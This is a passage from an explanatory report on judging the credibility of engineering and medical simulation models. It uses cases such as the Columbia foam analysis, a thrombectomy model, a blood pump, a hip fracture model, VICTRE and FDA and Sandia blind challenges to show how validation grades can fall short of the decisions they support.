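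On 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. The team stressed that nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit and that the piece was far larger than any in Crater's database, but it concluded from its analysis that there was no threat to a safe return. An hour later, McCormack summarised this to the mission's managers without the slides. He called Crater the official evaluation tool and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but he did not mention any uncertainty about Crater. No one asked a technical question. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, treated the damage as something to repair after landing, and the minutes left out the discussion.

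### Applicability analysis

Crater's mismatch was easy to quantify, but a test of a medical device can differ from its use in a patient in dozens of ways, many of which can't be quantified. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for such cases. It breaks the broad question of whether a test is relevant into smaller ones that specialists can answer with evidence.

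Luraghi, Bridio and colleagues (2021), in *Applicability analysis to evaluate credibility of an In Silico Thrombectomy procedure*, worked through the method for a simulated stroke treatment. In the real treatment, a doctor guides a thin tube to a blood clot in the brain, opens a small mesh device that grips the clot, and pulls both out. The twelve steps are:

1. **State the question.** Will a given device remove a given clot from a given place?
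2. **Describe the real use and the model of it.** The real use is a trial with hundreds of stroke patients. The model has rigid arteries, three possible devices and no blood flow.
3. **List the validation evidence and choose the most relevant item.** Luraghi and colleagues had five kinds of tests, ranging from squeezing clots to pulling one out of a silicone copy of brain arteries. They chose the silicone copy because its shape was closest to a patient's.
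4. **Describe that test and the model of it.** One person removed an artificial clot made of sheep's blood three times, always with the same device, in still salt water at 37 °C.
5. **List what the two models have in common.** They share the equations for the materials, the types of element and the stages of the simulation.
6. **List how the two models differ.** The artery shapes, devices and clots can all change from patient to patient.
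7. **List how the test differs from the real use.** For example, the test had silicone instead of living tissue and salt water instead of blood.
8. **Ask whether each shared feature still suits the real use, given the differences in step 7.** The rigid arteries are one such feature.
9. **Ask whether each changed feature is trustworthy.** The other two devices are an example.
10. **If the test measured a different quantity from the one the decision needs, justify the link.** Here both concern whether the clot comes out.
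11. **Ask whether the model as a whole leaves out anything that matters in the real use.**
12. **Make an overall judgement.**

Steps 8 and 9 contain most of the reasoning. On video, the silicone arteries did not appear to deform, and Luraghi and colleagues argued that real arteries have even less room to move because brain tissue surrounds them. They left out blood flow because the doctor stops it by inflating a balloon. They said a technique that lets blood keep flowing or adds suction would need a new analysis. A specialist can check these arguments because they consist of a difference and a physical reason why it should not matter.

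There is less evidence for using the model with a different device or type of clot. All the removal tests used the same device and red clots, which consist mainly of red blood cells. For the other two devices, the evidence covers folding and release but not gripping a clot. The evidence for white clots, which are stiffer and consist mainly of the protein fibrin, comes from squeezing samples.

Luraghi and colleagues also missed a gap that was evident from their own description. In step 2, they noted that a clot in their model cannot break apart. In real treatments, clots sometimes do, and a fragment can block a smaller artery further along. They should have discussed this in step 11, but they listed no additional questions about the clot there and judged the model credible.

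The method depends on people noticing such gaps. It has no score or pass mark, and the last step is explicitly subjective. V&V 40 includes applicability among its graded factors, but assigning the grade takes the same judgement. It would help if someone who did not build the model drew up the lists for steps 7 and 11 independently, because any item missing from those lists is also left out of the later steps.

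Teams can also use the method to plan their tests. If the parachute engineers had completed the first seven steps before the drops, they would have seen that none of the tests combined high speed with dense air. Luraghi and colleagues similarly recommend settling the question and the context of use before designing validation tests.

### When the tests do not reach the decision

Hu, Urbina and Mullins of Sandia describe the general problem in *A Perspective on the Integration of Verification and Validation into the Decision Making Process*. Engineers replace the question "Will this system work as intended?" with "Will it work in a representative scenario?", and at some point the scenario no longer represents the original question. The researchers advise against asking for predictions that a model cannot support. Instead, the decision-maker and the analysts should negotiate a use that the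 model can support and that still helps with the decision. If they can't, they can redesign the system, add a safety margin or gather more information.

For the parachute, the most direct remedy is a new test near 180 m/s in dense air. Hu and colleagues suggest judging such spending by total cost, which is the price of the work plus the probability of failure times the loss from a failure. If the test costs $5 million and a failure would cost $400 million, the test pays for itself when it lowers the probability of failure by more than 1.25 percentage points. They admit that nobody knows this reduction in advance. The test also lowers the probability only if the engineers act on a bad result, for example by strengthening the lines.

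When engineers can't test under the right conditions, they may still be able to use a *closer referent*, such as a parachute that has been folded for months, or a full-sized one instead of a scale model. Columbia's bolt catchers are a second warning. They hold on to pieces of the bolts that release the booster rockets, and NASA had certified them by extrapolating from tests of similar but not identical catchers. According to the investigation board's findings, which Spaceflight Now published, nobody had tested the flight hardware. When the board had a few samples tested, the samples lacked the required factor of safety.

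A *higher-fidelity model* can show whether new physics, such as tearing fabric, is likely to appear outside the tested range, but it needs validation too. Impact codes more detailed than Crater already existed in 2003 and could handle larger projectiles. Boeing and NASA had not approved them because matching them to test data would take a long time.

*Component-level evidence* covers the extreme conditions one part at a time. The engineers could pull the lines and fabric in a machine at the force expected in the emergency, and measure the canopy's drag in a wind tunnel. In its 2026 handbook, NASA recommends starting with low levels of assembly, because parts are easier to understand before they interact. Once a part's behaviour is well established, engineers can hold that part of the model constant and look for errors elsewhere. Component tests do not show how the parts behave together, such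 as whether the canopy opens unevenly and loads a few lines more than the rest.

A *wider margin* allows for the error that nobody can measure, but the team has to decide how wide to make it. In the drop tests, the error rose steadily with dynamic pressure, by about 2.4 percentage points per 1,000 Pa. If that trend continued, the error would reach about 33% at 14,580 Pa, and a margin based on the largest error in the tests, 7%, would be far too small. Even 33% could be too low, because the trend is extrapolated from four points and could steepen.

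The team can also give the model *less influence*, for example by using it only to choose the worst case for a physical test, as the stent manufacturer did. Or it can shrink the domain of operation, such as by flying a slower ascent so that an escape never happens at such a high dynamic pressure. A slower ascent may use more fuel or reduce the payload, but the validation evidence would then cover the decision.

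Sometimes nobody can test the complete system in its real setting before the decision. Sandia faces this with nuclear weapons, which the United States last tested with a nuclear explosion in 1992. Hu and colleagues cite a 2006 Sandia framework that requires analysts to quantify natural variation and lack of knowledge separately, and to include the uncertainty in the performance thresholds. It also requires them to disclose all the information behind the decision, so that others can understand, trace and reproduce it.

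SIMCor's *SOP for validation of in silico models* (2023), a procedure from a European research project on heart implants, takes a more gradual approach by arranging validation in tiers. Bench tests, experiments on tissue outside the body and short animal trials come first and build trust in engineering quantities. Longer animal trials and data from past patients follow, with simulated groups of patients as support. An applicability analysis then examines the remaining differences between the evidence and the intended use. The procedure reduces the need for new trials on people, but its upper tier still depends on animal and clinical data, so it suits a new version of a familiar implant better than a device with no predecessors.

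Early uses of a system can supply the missing data. NASA's handbook allows a team to extend the domain of validation when measurements from operation confirm a prediction made outside it, and advises keeping those data for this purpose. A programme can therefore start in mild conditions and move to harsher ones in small steps, checking the predictions as it goes. This would work for the parachute in ordinary landings but not in an emergency escape, because a crew would already be on board the first time it was used in those conditions.

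## Completed assessments and what they found

Published assessments show which credibility factors cause the most trouble in practice and whether grading a model changes how people use it. In one, the team ruled against its own model because the tests were too far removed from the decision the model was meant to inform.

### A blood pump model that fell short for the implant

Tina Morrison of the FDA, Goodin and four other researchers published the blood pump assessment in 2019, and Goodin and Taskin also describe it. The pump is a generic design that the FDA uses for testing simulations. The FDA (2026) offers the pump's blood-damage measurements to modellers so they can check their methods before assessing their own devices. The FDA has also compared measurements from the pump with blind predictions from several laboratories.

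In both contexts of use, the question was whether the pump damages too many red blood cells. The model estimates the damage with a formula:

D = A × τ^β × t^α

D is the fraction of haemoglobin that leaks out of the cells in one pass through the pump, τ is the shear stress on the blood, and t is how long the stress lasts. A, β and α come from experiments, and published values differ. The formula can magnify errors in the flow. If β is 2, a stress 10% too high gives damage 21% too high. A model can therefore predict the pump's pressure well but the blood damage poorly.

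The validation used pressure readings, flow measurements with a blood substitute, and tests of damage to pig or human blood. The flow and damage tests each had five repeats per operating condition. Researchers ran the same damage tests on a heart pump that regulators had already approved, and the damage it caused set the limit, so a relative damage below 1 is acceptable. The published damage figures are hypothetical, so the case illustrates the method but is not evidence of the model's quality.

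| Operating condition | Blood tests? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Damage acceptable |
| 2 | Yes | Damage may exceed the limit |
| 3 | Yes | Damage may exceed the limit |
| 4 | No | Damage acceptable, if the model's error is similar to that at condition 1 |
| 5 | No | Model not credible enough to tell |

Conditions 4 and 5 matter only for the implant, because that is where the manufacturer would rely on the model alone. Morrison's team concluded that the model was not credible over the implant's whole operating range. The manufacturer would need more evidence, such as animal tests or a comparison with the measured damage from a pump already on the market. The assumption behind condition 4 also seems generous, unless that condition is more like condition 1 than 2 or 3.

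A better model would not resolve the uncertainty in conditions 2 and 3, where the blood measurements themselves may be above the limit. The manufacturer would have to run more tests or change the pump.

The team had met its goals for applicability. The blood tests measured the same quantity that the model predicted, and the three tests covered conditions with a high potential for damage. The model still failed because its uncertainty was too wide compared with the distance to the limit, and none of the applicability grades covers that comparison. The team found this only when it judged all the evidence together at the end.

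### A hip fracture model whose main output nobody could test

*Credibility assessment of computational models according to ASME V&V40* (Aldieri, Curreli and colleagues, 2023) grades a model from Bologna that estimates a person's risk of breaking a hip in a fall. The question of interest was which dose of a new osteoporosis drug works best in people aged 55 and over. Drug companies test doses in phase II trials, the middle stage of testing, and usually compare patients' bone density on a flat X-ray scan. Density explains only 60 to 75% of the variance in fracture risk. In the proposed context of use, the company would use the model to calculate the average change in predicted fracture risk for each dose, then choose the dose with the best result.

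The model works in four steps:

1. It builds a three-dimensional thigh bone from a CT scan and assigns a stiffness to each part according to its density.
2. It calculates the force that would break the bone for 28 directions of fall and interpolates between them.
3. It simulates one million sideways falls for a person of that height and weight, with random speeds, postures and padding.
4. It divides the number of falls that break the bone by the total number of falls.

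Aldieri and colleagues rated the consequence of a wrong decision as low, because every dose in the trial would lie between the minimum effective and the maximum tolerable dose from phase I. Instead of model influence, they used regulatory impact, which compares the model with the established method for answering the same question. They rated it high because the model would replace the density scan entirely. Together, the two ratings give a risk of 3 on a five-point map.

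The low consequence rating is debatable. Aldieri and colleagues argued that a poorly chosen dose would not keep an effective drug off the market, because a drug much better than its competitor would still succeed in phase III. This argument is weaker for a drug with a modest advantage. A medium consequence rating would have made the risk 4.

Most of the validation evidence came from earlier studies. In experiments on cadaver bones, with more than 600 strain measurements, the model's error was about 7% of the largest measured strain. It predicted the breaking force with an average error below 15%. Researchers also tested whether the model could distinguish 49 women from Sheffield who had broken a hip from 49 who had not. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fracture patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen woman without a fracture,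 which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The model's AUC was 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.75 for bone density. Aldieri and colleagues report that the two groups were matched on bone density score, age, height and weight. Matching on bone density makes it harder to separate the groups by density, so the comparison may overstate the model's advantage.

To find out how much each choice in the model matters, the team varied it and recorded the effect on the predicted risk.

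| What the team varied | Effect on predicted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One million simulated falls or ten million | Under 0.5 |
| 28 fall directions or 496 | Under 2 on average |
| Size of the steps in bone stiffness | 4 |
| The outline of the bone on the scan | Under 7 |
| The outline, the scanner's calibration and the reference points on the bone, all together | Under 12 |
| The formula that converts density to stiffness | Under 18 |

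The formula in the last row is E = 6850 × ρ^1.49, where E is stiffness and ρ is density. The exponent could plausibly lie between 1.14 and 1.84. Aldieri and colleagues accepted the large effect because a trial would use only the change in a patient's risk. They argued that this change would depend only on what the drug does to the bone, since the formula stays the same before and after treatment.

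The error does not cancel completely, however. If a drug raises bone density by 5%, stiffness rises by 5.7% with the lowest plausible exponent and by 9.4% with the highest, so the model could misjudge the size of the benefit considerably. It would probably still rank the doses correctly, because the same formula applies to all of them, and answering the question requires only the ranking. The ranking would fail if the drug also made bone stiffer or weaker at a given density, and did so more at some doses than at others.

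Aldieri and colleagues graded 20 of V&V 40's 23 scales and considered the other three not applicable. They rated credibility high on ten and medium on eight. The two applicability factors were the hardest to satisfy, and both got low to medium. The decision would rest on a change in risk over time, but the team had no group of patients with two CT scans, so it could not compare a predicted change with a real one. The Sheffield group also included only postmenopausal women, with an average age of 75, whereas the question of interest covers everyone aged 55 and over.

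Some of the high grades also look optimistic. The sensitivity study received the top level, "comprehensive", but the team ran much of it on only one of the 101 patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* warns against relying on a single patient in tests of numerical error, because the error may be much larger in other patients. Agreement with measurements also received the top level, although the error in the breaking force may have been as high as 15%. That level requires only that the team find the agreement satisfactory in all comparisons, with no limit on the error.

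The team judged the model credible enough for its context of use. The assessment was part of a request to the European Medicines Agency for advice on qualifying the model, and Aldieri and colleagues acknowledged that the model still lacked clinical validation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Validation of BBCT-hip*, the Rizzoli Orthopaedic Institute in Bologna is now recruiting 150 people who have broken a hip and 150 who have not. Tundra Space's *Clinical Validation of BBCT-hip Methodology for Femur Fracture Risk Prediction* lists the participants as women aged 65 to 85 and the end date as November 2030. The researchers will follow the group without fractures to see whether the model predicts later fractures. The study is observational and assigns no drug, so it is not designed to test the effect of a treatment.

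### Models that help engineers choose a design

Requirements are easier for models with a smaller role in the decision. One example is the medium-risk heart model for choosing the speed of an implanted pump. Animal tests and clinical trials will check its results. The model was used to assess whether a chosen speed opens the aortic valve fully and supplies enough blood over the range of heart rates and pumping strengths expected in patients with heart failure.

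On two pipe-flow problems with known solutions, the largest error was below 2.4%. The team then ran six experiments on a mechanical copy of the circulation, varying the heart rate, the pumping strength and the pump's speed. The model matched the experiments best in the middle of the range and worst at the highest pump speed.

Goodin and Taskin report that the credibility factors met or exceeded the goals for medium risk, though not all reached the top level. The team then used the model to predict the range of speeds that opens the valve and gives the desired flow. The model is least accurate at high speeds, near the upper limit that the engineers want to find. There the pump may take over so much of the flow that the valve stays shut, which is one of the failures covered by the question of interest. This inaccuracy is tolerable for a first estimate, provided that the later tests concentrate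 on high speeds.

Engineers used a model of a spinal fusion cage, an implant that holds two vertebrae apart, to estimate whether the cage would sink into the bone. The model risk was low. *In silico medical device testing* reports that the researchers did less extensive mesh and sensitivity studies than those in an earlier medium-risk assessment and used no human cadaver bones. They justified the reduced work by the lower risk, as V&V 40 intends, and judged the model credible enough.

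ASME's tibial tray example, which uses a model to choose the tray size for fatigue testing, also concerns design. According to the University of Minnesota's *CM&S for Medical Device Development and Clinical Practice*, Brandon Lurie of the implant maker W. L. Gore led the working group, and publication was expected in the first half of 2025. The example was published in 2026.

A model with this role has to rank the sizes correctly, which it can do despite large errors if the errors are similar across sizes. Suppose the peak stress is 200 megapascals in one tray and 190 in another. If the model is 12% too low for both, it predicts 176 and 167 and correctly ranks the first tray higher. If it is 12% too low for the first and exact for the second, it predicts 176 and 190 and ranks them in the wrong order. For this kind of decision, validation on several sizes is more useful than many repeats on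 one.

### Simulated trials and the real trials they copied

The FDA's VICTRE project simulated a whole clinical trial. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, asked whether tomosynthesis finds breast tumours better than ordinary mammography. Mammography takes a flat X-ray picture, while tomosynthesis combines pictures from many angles, 25 in this case, into a three-dimensional image.

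A real trial with 326 women at seven sites and 31 radiologists had already compared the two methods for one Siemens machine. It took about four years. The FDA team generated 2,986 virtual women with different breast sizes and densities, inserted tumours into about two thirds of them, and simulated both kinds of image. Thirty computer programs took the place of the radiologists. The main result was the difference in AUC between the two methods, where a positive difference favours tomosynthesis.

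| | Simulated trial | Real trial | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tumours | +0.059 | +0.043 | 0.9 |
| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 | 1.3 |
| Microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) | +0.027 | −0.047 | 2.3 |

Chance often produces a gap of one standard error but rarely one of more than two. The results of the simulated and real trials are therefore compatible overall and for masses. For calcium specks, the results have opposite signs, and chance does not easily explain the difference, although the real trial had only 29 such tumours.

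Badano and colleagues suggested two explanations. The radiologists' trial counted any tumour with calcium in it, whereas the simulation had only pure clusters of specks. The virtual women also did not move, so tiny specks may have looked sharper than in real life. If movement is the cause, the simulation probably favours tomosynthesis, because a woman has more time to move during 25 exposures than during one.

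The overall agreement also depends partly on the mix of tumours. Half of the simulated tumours were masses and half were specks, but the real trial had about three masses for every tumour with specks. With the trial's mix, the simulated gain would rise to about 0.074, further from the real gain of 0.043. That gap of about 1.7 standard errors could still be due to chance, but the agreement would be weaker than in the published comparison.

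The developers adjusted the simulated tumours until mammography performed about as well as in earlier reports, but they did not look at the simulated results for tomosynthesis while building the models. The mammography result therefore partly reflects calibration, and the advantage of tomosynthesis is closer to a real prediction.

VICTRE appeared in the same month as V&V 40, and Badano and colleagues gave no risk rating or graded factors. If a manufacturer had offered the simulation in place of the trial, the model's risk would have been high, because its influence would have been as high as possible and a wrong answer could have meant missed cancers. Applicability would have been the hardest factor. The simulated tumours were 5 millimetres wide and had one shape per type, while most of the tumours in the trial were at least 10 millimetres wide. About 15% of the trial's tumours were of types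 that the simulation left out. The computer readers were also given the exact location to check, so the simulation didn't test the search for a tumour.

The simulation took 1.75 years and about a third of the resources of the real trial. It did not change a regulatory decision, because the manufacturer had already submitted the real trial to the FDA. Badano and colleagues concluded that the simulated data would have led to a similar decision, and they see simulated trials as a complement to human trials.

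*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* reviews VICTRE and seven other simulated trials. One used more than 11,000 simple virtual hearts to compare how well two implanted defibrillators distinguish between kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. Its result matched that of a real trial called RIGHT, which had contradicted its investigators' hypothesis. This is stronger evidence than matching an expected result, but the simulation came after the trial.

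Another simulated trial used 164 virtual patients to test a mesh tube that slows the blood in a brain aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) until it clots. The modellers counted the treatment as a success if the blood slowed by more than 35%, and compared the success rate with three earlier clinical trials. The 35% threshold is a stand-in for whether the aneurysm closes, which is what doctors want to know. Any simulated trial that predicts an engineering quantity needs such a link to the patient's health. In 2024 the FDA scientists and their co-authors knew of no one who had validated a link of this kind, or a model of a doctor's behaviour, with independent data. There is at least evidence that computer readers like VICTRE's track human performance when the target is roughly round and the background has no strong directional pattern.

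The review also describes a statistical method in which a company runs a real trial and a simulated one in parallel. The more closely the two agree, the more virtual patients count towards the final result, up to a limit set beforehand. If they disagree badly, no virtual patients count. In the example of broken heart leads, a simulation that predicts too many failures loses less weight than one that predicts too few. The model's credibility directly affects the decision, because a company with a poor model must rely on real patients.

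### Two NASA examples and a proposal for cell biology

NASA's space station power prediction received the top validation grade, which few models behind critical decisions could match. Measurements from operation support such a grade, but they also lower a model's influence in NASA's risk matrix, so the best validation grades tend to go to models that decision-makers depend on less.

Blattnig and colleagues assessed the hurricane study on an early scale and gave it a low validation grade. To address this, the researcher would have to estimate the errors in the old storm records and check whether they changed the result.

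*Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* (Tatka et al., 2023) considers how NASA's scale and V&V 40 could apply to models of the chemical reactions inside living cells. It describes V&V 40's guidance on verification as particularly relevant. Validation is likely to be harder in this field, because modellers often need most of the available measurements to estimate the model's parameters.

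### Patterns across the assessments

The numerical factors are usually the easiest to satisfy because a team can refine a mesh or simulate another million falls with more computer time. These factors received high grades in the hip assessment. Applicability improves only with new evidence from the conditions the decision concerns, which may mean a second CT scan after months of treatment or blood tests at the pump's operating extremes.

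The risk rating visibly affects the amount of work, as the spinal cage shows, but it has less effect on the decision. Among the graded medical models, only the blood pump model received a verdict that would have stopped its user. Some teams also make a clear answer difficult by asking about the model instead of the device. For example, Park and Lee's second question was whether their validated model could accurately predict how new plate shapes would perform, but a yes would not tell a surgeon whether those plates are strong enough.

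Developers often grade their own models. Viceconti, who helped assess the hip model, had also co-written the earlier studies behind it. The hip and spinal cage teams both acknowledged that choosing and judging the activities takes interpretation. If a second team graded the same model from the same evidence, comparing the results could show how much the levels depend on the assessor.

Few of these publications report a failed assessment, and the clearest failure uses hypothetical data. This is probably in part because companies have little to gain from publishing a rejected model, and because a team that falls short can improve the model or narrow its use before publishing. Those changes are good engineering, but the first result goes unreported. Park and Lee reported outputs that missed their accuracy criteria, but they explained the misses and kept the model.

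Without more failures, nobody can tell how well the grades separate good models from bad ones. That would require comparing a model's grades with how its predictions later turned out, which the published cases rarely allow. The hip model was graded, but the outcome of the decision it was meant to support is unknown. VICTRE can be compared with a real trial but has no grades.

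## How a good grade can mislead

A credibility grade is useful to a decision-maker only if models with good grades tend to predict better than models with poor ones. Critics of the schemes doubt this link, and blind tests, in which modellers predict a result before seeing the measurements, have so far provided little evidence for it.

### Grades have no error rate

NASA's scale does not specify how often the predictions of a model with a 3 for validation turn out right, or how large their errors are, so nobody can check a 3 the way they can check a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain, by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast. The levels show only an order, so a manager who accepts a model with a 3 and rejects one with a 2 cannot tell how much risk this avoids.

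When grades are numbers, it is easy to forget that the steps between them may not be equal. *Credibility Framework* (Orient, Clay and Verstraete, 2020) describes software that Sandia National Laboratories uses to collect evidence and grades for its own scale. The software averages the grades from several assessors. Suppose two assessors give model A a 1 and a 3 for validation, and both give model B a 2. Both models average 2, but the tie is meaningful only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. If a 3 were worth 5 points, A would average 3 and B would still average 2.

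The average also hides the disagreement about model A, which a decision-maker would probably want to know about first. Orient and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are imprecise. The software records each assessor's role, such as customer, analyst or experimentalist, so it would be better to report the grades separately.

### Careful work and accurate predictions

Barna Szabó, of the simulation software company Engineering Software Research and Development, objects that the NASA and ASME standards assess credibility rather than reliability. In his terms, credibility depends on whether a team carried out the appropriate checks, and reliability depends on how accurately the model predicts the quantities that matter to the decision. He argues that a model can comply with the standards and still have no estimate of the error in those quantities.

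Only one of NASA's eleven factors, validation, directly compares predictions with measurements, and four cover review and process management. The uncertainty grade does not depend on how large the uncertainty is, and a team may report that it has no estimate.

Accuracy affects the grades through the limits a project sets for numerical errors and for agreement with measurements. A good grade is therefore most likely to mislead about accuracy when those limits are loose. A typical sign is a report with many 3s and no error range for any prediction.

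Szabó wants an error estimate for each quantity instead. In one of his examples, engineers must report every safety margin of a spacecraft to within 3%. If the design rules are settled, they can do this mainly by refining the calculation until the answer stops changing, which they know how to do.

In a harder example from Szabó, a helicopter is damaged in a war zone, and the commanding officer must either destroy it or have it flown 250 miles for repair. The officer needs the probability of a catastrophic failure. But Szabó holds that predictions are reliable only within the *domain of calibration*, the range that a model's assumptions and the data behind its parameters can support. Nobody is likely to have data on a helicopter with this particular damage. Under his rule, the officer would then be right not to trust the model, but would still have to decide. A graded assessment could at least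 show which evidence is missing.

Szabó also considers most model development projects "improper", either because the model's formulation is inconsistent or because the method cannot estimate and control its numerical errors. He gives no count of such projects in the article, and his company has a commercial interest in software that controls these errors.

### Agreement with a wrong measurement

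A validation grade can be wrong because the measurement the model is compared with is wrong. NASA's 2026 handbook calls rejecting a valid model the *model builder's risk* and accepting an invalid one the *model user's risk*. NASA considers the model user's risk potentially the most dangerous, because people have little incentive to look for errors when the model and the measurement agree well.

For example, the lander's model predicted a battery temperature of −8 °C in the vacuum chamber, and the sensor read −10 °C. Suppose the sensor was touching a warm bracket and the battery was really at −17 °C. The comparison would look good, but the battery would be 9 °C colder than predicted and only 3 °C above the temperature at which it fails. NASA lists nearby heat sources among the common causes of false readings. It also warns that the instruments on test equipment are often there to keep the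 equipment safe and may be too crude for validating a model.

NASA's remedy is to check the measurements as rigorously as the model. The modellers and test engineers should understand each other's methods but not exchange results before the comparison, which amounts to a blind test. But no validation level requires this, so a team that looked at the data while building its model can get the same grade as one that did not.

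### Who assigns the grade

Under V&V 40, a team that grades its own model can also write the scale. The stent manufacturer, for example, tested six stents and reached only level (b) for test samples. It could have reached the top level by redefining it as "five or more samples". Results that match the goals on every factor are also suspicious, since real test programmes usually fall short somewhere.

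NASA recommends that an assessment state what role the assessors had in developing or using the model. This shows readers which grades to check first, though it does not remove any bias. NASA's technical review factor, which V&V 40 lacks, protects better against bias.

### Complying with the standard and scoring well

The NASA standard's requirements mostly concern what a team records and reports, while its levels rate the quality of the evidence. NASA states in the handbook that there is no correlation between meeting the requirements and reaching particular levels. This describes how the standard works and is not a statistical finding.

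A team that never validated its model can comply by recording this and warning the decision-maker. A team that compared its model with careful tests of the real system would not comply if it never documented the model's permissible uses, although its evidence might deserve a 3.

A buyer who reads "complies with NASA-STD-7009B" in a supplier's proposal can conclude that the supplier has disclosed what it did, but not that the model is good. Szabó thinks organisations often treat compliance as sufficient evidence, a mistake the standard cannot prevent. The buyer has to ask for the levels, the thresholds and the reasons for any gaps.

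### Blind tests of blood-flow simulations

The FDA has organised two blind comparisons of flow simulations. In the first, 28 groups simulated the flow through a nozzle, a tube 12 millimetres wide with a 4-millimetre throat. The FDA specified the dimensions, flow rates and fluid properties, and the groups chose their own software, mesh and equations. Three laboratories measured the velocity in real copies of the nozzle.

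Stewart, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Preliminary Results of FDA's "Critical Path" Project*, compared the results at two flow rates. The simulations were similar where the fluid entered the nozzle. In the throat and just beyond it, the predicted velocities along the centre line varied by 65 to 75%, while the measurements downstream varied by less than 20% between laboratories. One main cause of the spread in predictions was that some groups used turbulent-flow equations where the flow was still smooth.

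Seven participants called themselves experts, eleven intermediate and nine beginners. These self-ratings did not seem to affect how well their simulations matched the measurements. People may judge their own skill badly, so experience could still matter. But the result is a reason to distrust any grade that depends on how modellers describe themselves.

In *Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations Using FDA's Idealized Medical Device*, Toma (2018) repeated the exercise with 33 users, mostly beginners. He told them all to check whether a finer or coarser mesh changed their results. When he later asked for proof, only 13 had done it, so an assessor who assumed that everyone had followed the instruction would have been wrong about 20 of them.

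The predictions were about equally scattered whether or not users had checked their mesh. Only two matched the measurements, both from users who had done the check, and that is too few to show how much it helps. The study does suggest that a model can be badly wrong even after a mesh check, which earns credit for verification.

The second comparison used the FDA's generic blood pump. *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study* (Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, 2022) covers 24 submissions for six operating conditions, with flows of 2.5 to 7 litres a minute. The participants received the pump's shape, the properties of the blood and the measured flow at the inlet, but no other measurements.

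| Quantity | What counted as accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Within two standard deviations of the average measurement | 10 of 24 submissions were accurate at all six conditions |
| Velocity | Within 20% in each of three regions, at three conditions | None of those ten was accurate everywhere |
| Blood damage | Within one standard deviation | 1 of 6 usable submissions was accurate at all six conditions |
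| Blood damage relative to one reference condition | Within one standard deviation | 4 of 8 submissions were accurate at all conditions |

No submission was accurate on every quantity at every condition. A manufacturer could validate its model only on pressure, pass at all six conditions, and still mispredict the flow, which is what damages the blood.

The criterion for blood damage was also lenient. The standard deviation of the measured damage across repeats was 58 to 133% of the average, so a prediction could be more than 50% too high or too low and still count as accurate. Even so, the other five usable submissions met the criterion in only 8 of 30 predictions, and many predictions were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Relative damage was easier to predict, which supports using such models to compare operating conditions.

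Only one submission predicted the blood damage correctly at all six conditions, but it got the pressure wrong at all six and the velocity wrong in many places. Ponnaluri and colleagues suspect that this team happened to choose good values for the constants in the damage formula. If the team had listed blood damage as its only important output, it could have claimed a 3 for validation on NASA's scale, even though its model may have been right by luck. A reviewer should therefore check the list of important outputs before the grade, and check whether the model also predicts intermediate quantities such as pressure and velocity correctly.

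Some modelling choices affected accuracy for one quantity but not for another. Fourteen submissions treated the pump's rotor as frozen in one position, and ten simulated it turning. The two groups had similar errors in pressure. But at one condition, the measurements showed fast flow reaching the pump's outer wall. Of the simulations the researchers could compare, all those with a turning rotor predicted this and none with a frozen rotor did.

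### Sandia's fracture challenges

Sandia has run similar tests for cracks in metal. In the first, in 2012, thirteen teams predicted how a small steel plate with a notch and three holes would tear. The teams had the results of standard strength tests on the same steel. The experimenters tested the new shape only after issuing the challenge, so they could not reveal anything about the outcome beforehand.

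The predictions varied widely. In ten of the thirteen plates that the experimenters measured, the spacing between the holes and the notch differed from the drawing by more than the tolerance, which seems to have affected the path of the crack. A model could therefore be right about a plate that matched the drawing but wrong about the plates that were tested.

A second challenge, with 14 teams, used a titanium sheet. In the third, 21 teams predicted the failure of a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reported that all the teams correctly predicted where the crack would start and its general path, and that they predicted the overall deformation and failure better than teams in the earlier challenges had.

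Kramer and colleagues attribute the improvement to more mature models and to lessons from the earlier challenges. The third problem may also have been easier. All its bars failed in the same way, because the holes concentrated the stress so strongly that small flaws in the metal hardly mattered. The 2012 plate, by contrast, had three competing places where the crack could go. The later teams also had scans of the actual bars.

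These tests probably overstate the errors in a finished assessment. The participants were volunteers, and they could not correct their models against measurements of the new shape, as a manufacturer would. The results are a better guide to the errors that occur when a team uses its model on a design or condition that nobody has tested.

### Whether assessors agree and grades predict error

The published assessments of the hip and bone-plate models each give only one team's grades, so they don't show whether different assessors would agree. A study comparing two teams' grades for the same model would have to allow for agreement by chance, which is high when most grades are 2s and 3s. Suppose two assessors each grade 20 items, giving twelve a 3 and eight a 2. If they assigned these grades at random, they would still agree on about ten items, so agreement on 14 would be only a modest improvement.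 The study would also need models of varying quality, because assessors agree more easily about very good and very bad ones.

The blind tests measured the models' errors but didn't grade the models, so they can't show whether grades predict error. They do include a few things that resemble graded factors, such as the fineness of the mesh. In the pump study, Ponnaluri and colleagues found no strong link between the mesh and accuracy, but they caution that the groups differed in many other ways.

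In their list of submissions, none of the five with fewer than 3 million mesh cells was among the ten that predicted the pressure correctly throughout. The submission with the finest mesh, at 76.5 million cells, was not among the ten either, though one with 3.4 million was. If NASA's factors work in the same way, a low grade would be more informative than a high one.

The pump measurements are public, so someone could test directly whether better-graded models make smaller errors. Independent assessors would grade each model from its documentation before a new round of predictions, and the organisers would then compare the grades with the errors. With 24 models, the correlation would have to be about 0.4 or more to stand out from chance. A test of this size could therefore miss a weak but useful relationship, so several rounds would be better.

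### The case for grading anyway

Defenders of the schemes mostly do not claim that a grade predicts error. NASA says the purpose of an assessment is to discuss what affects the credibility of the results. The decision-maker and the Technical Authority then decide together whether the evidence is acceptable. NASA also calls its eleven factors a minimum and encourages teams to add others that matter for their type of model.

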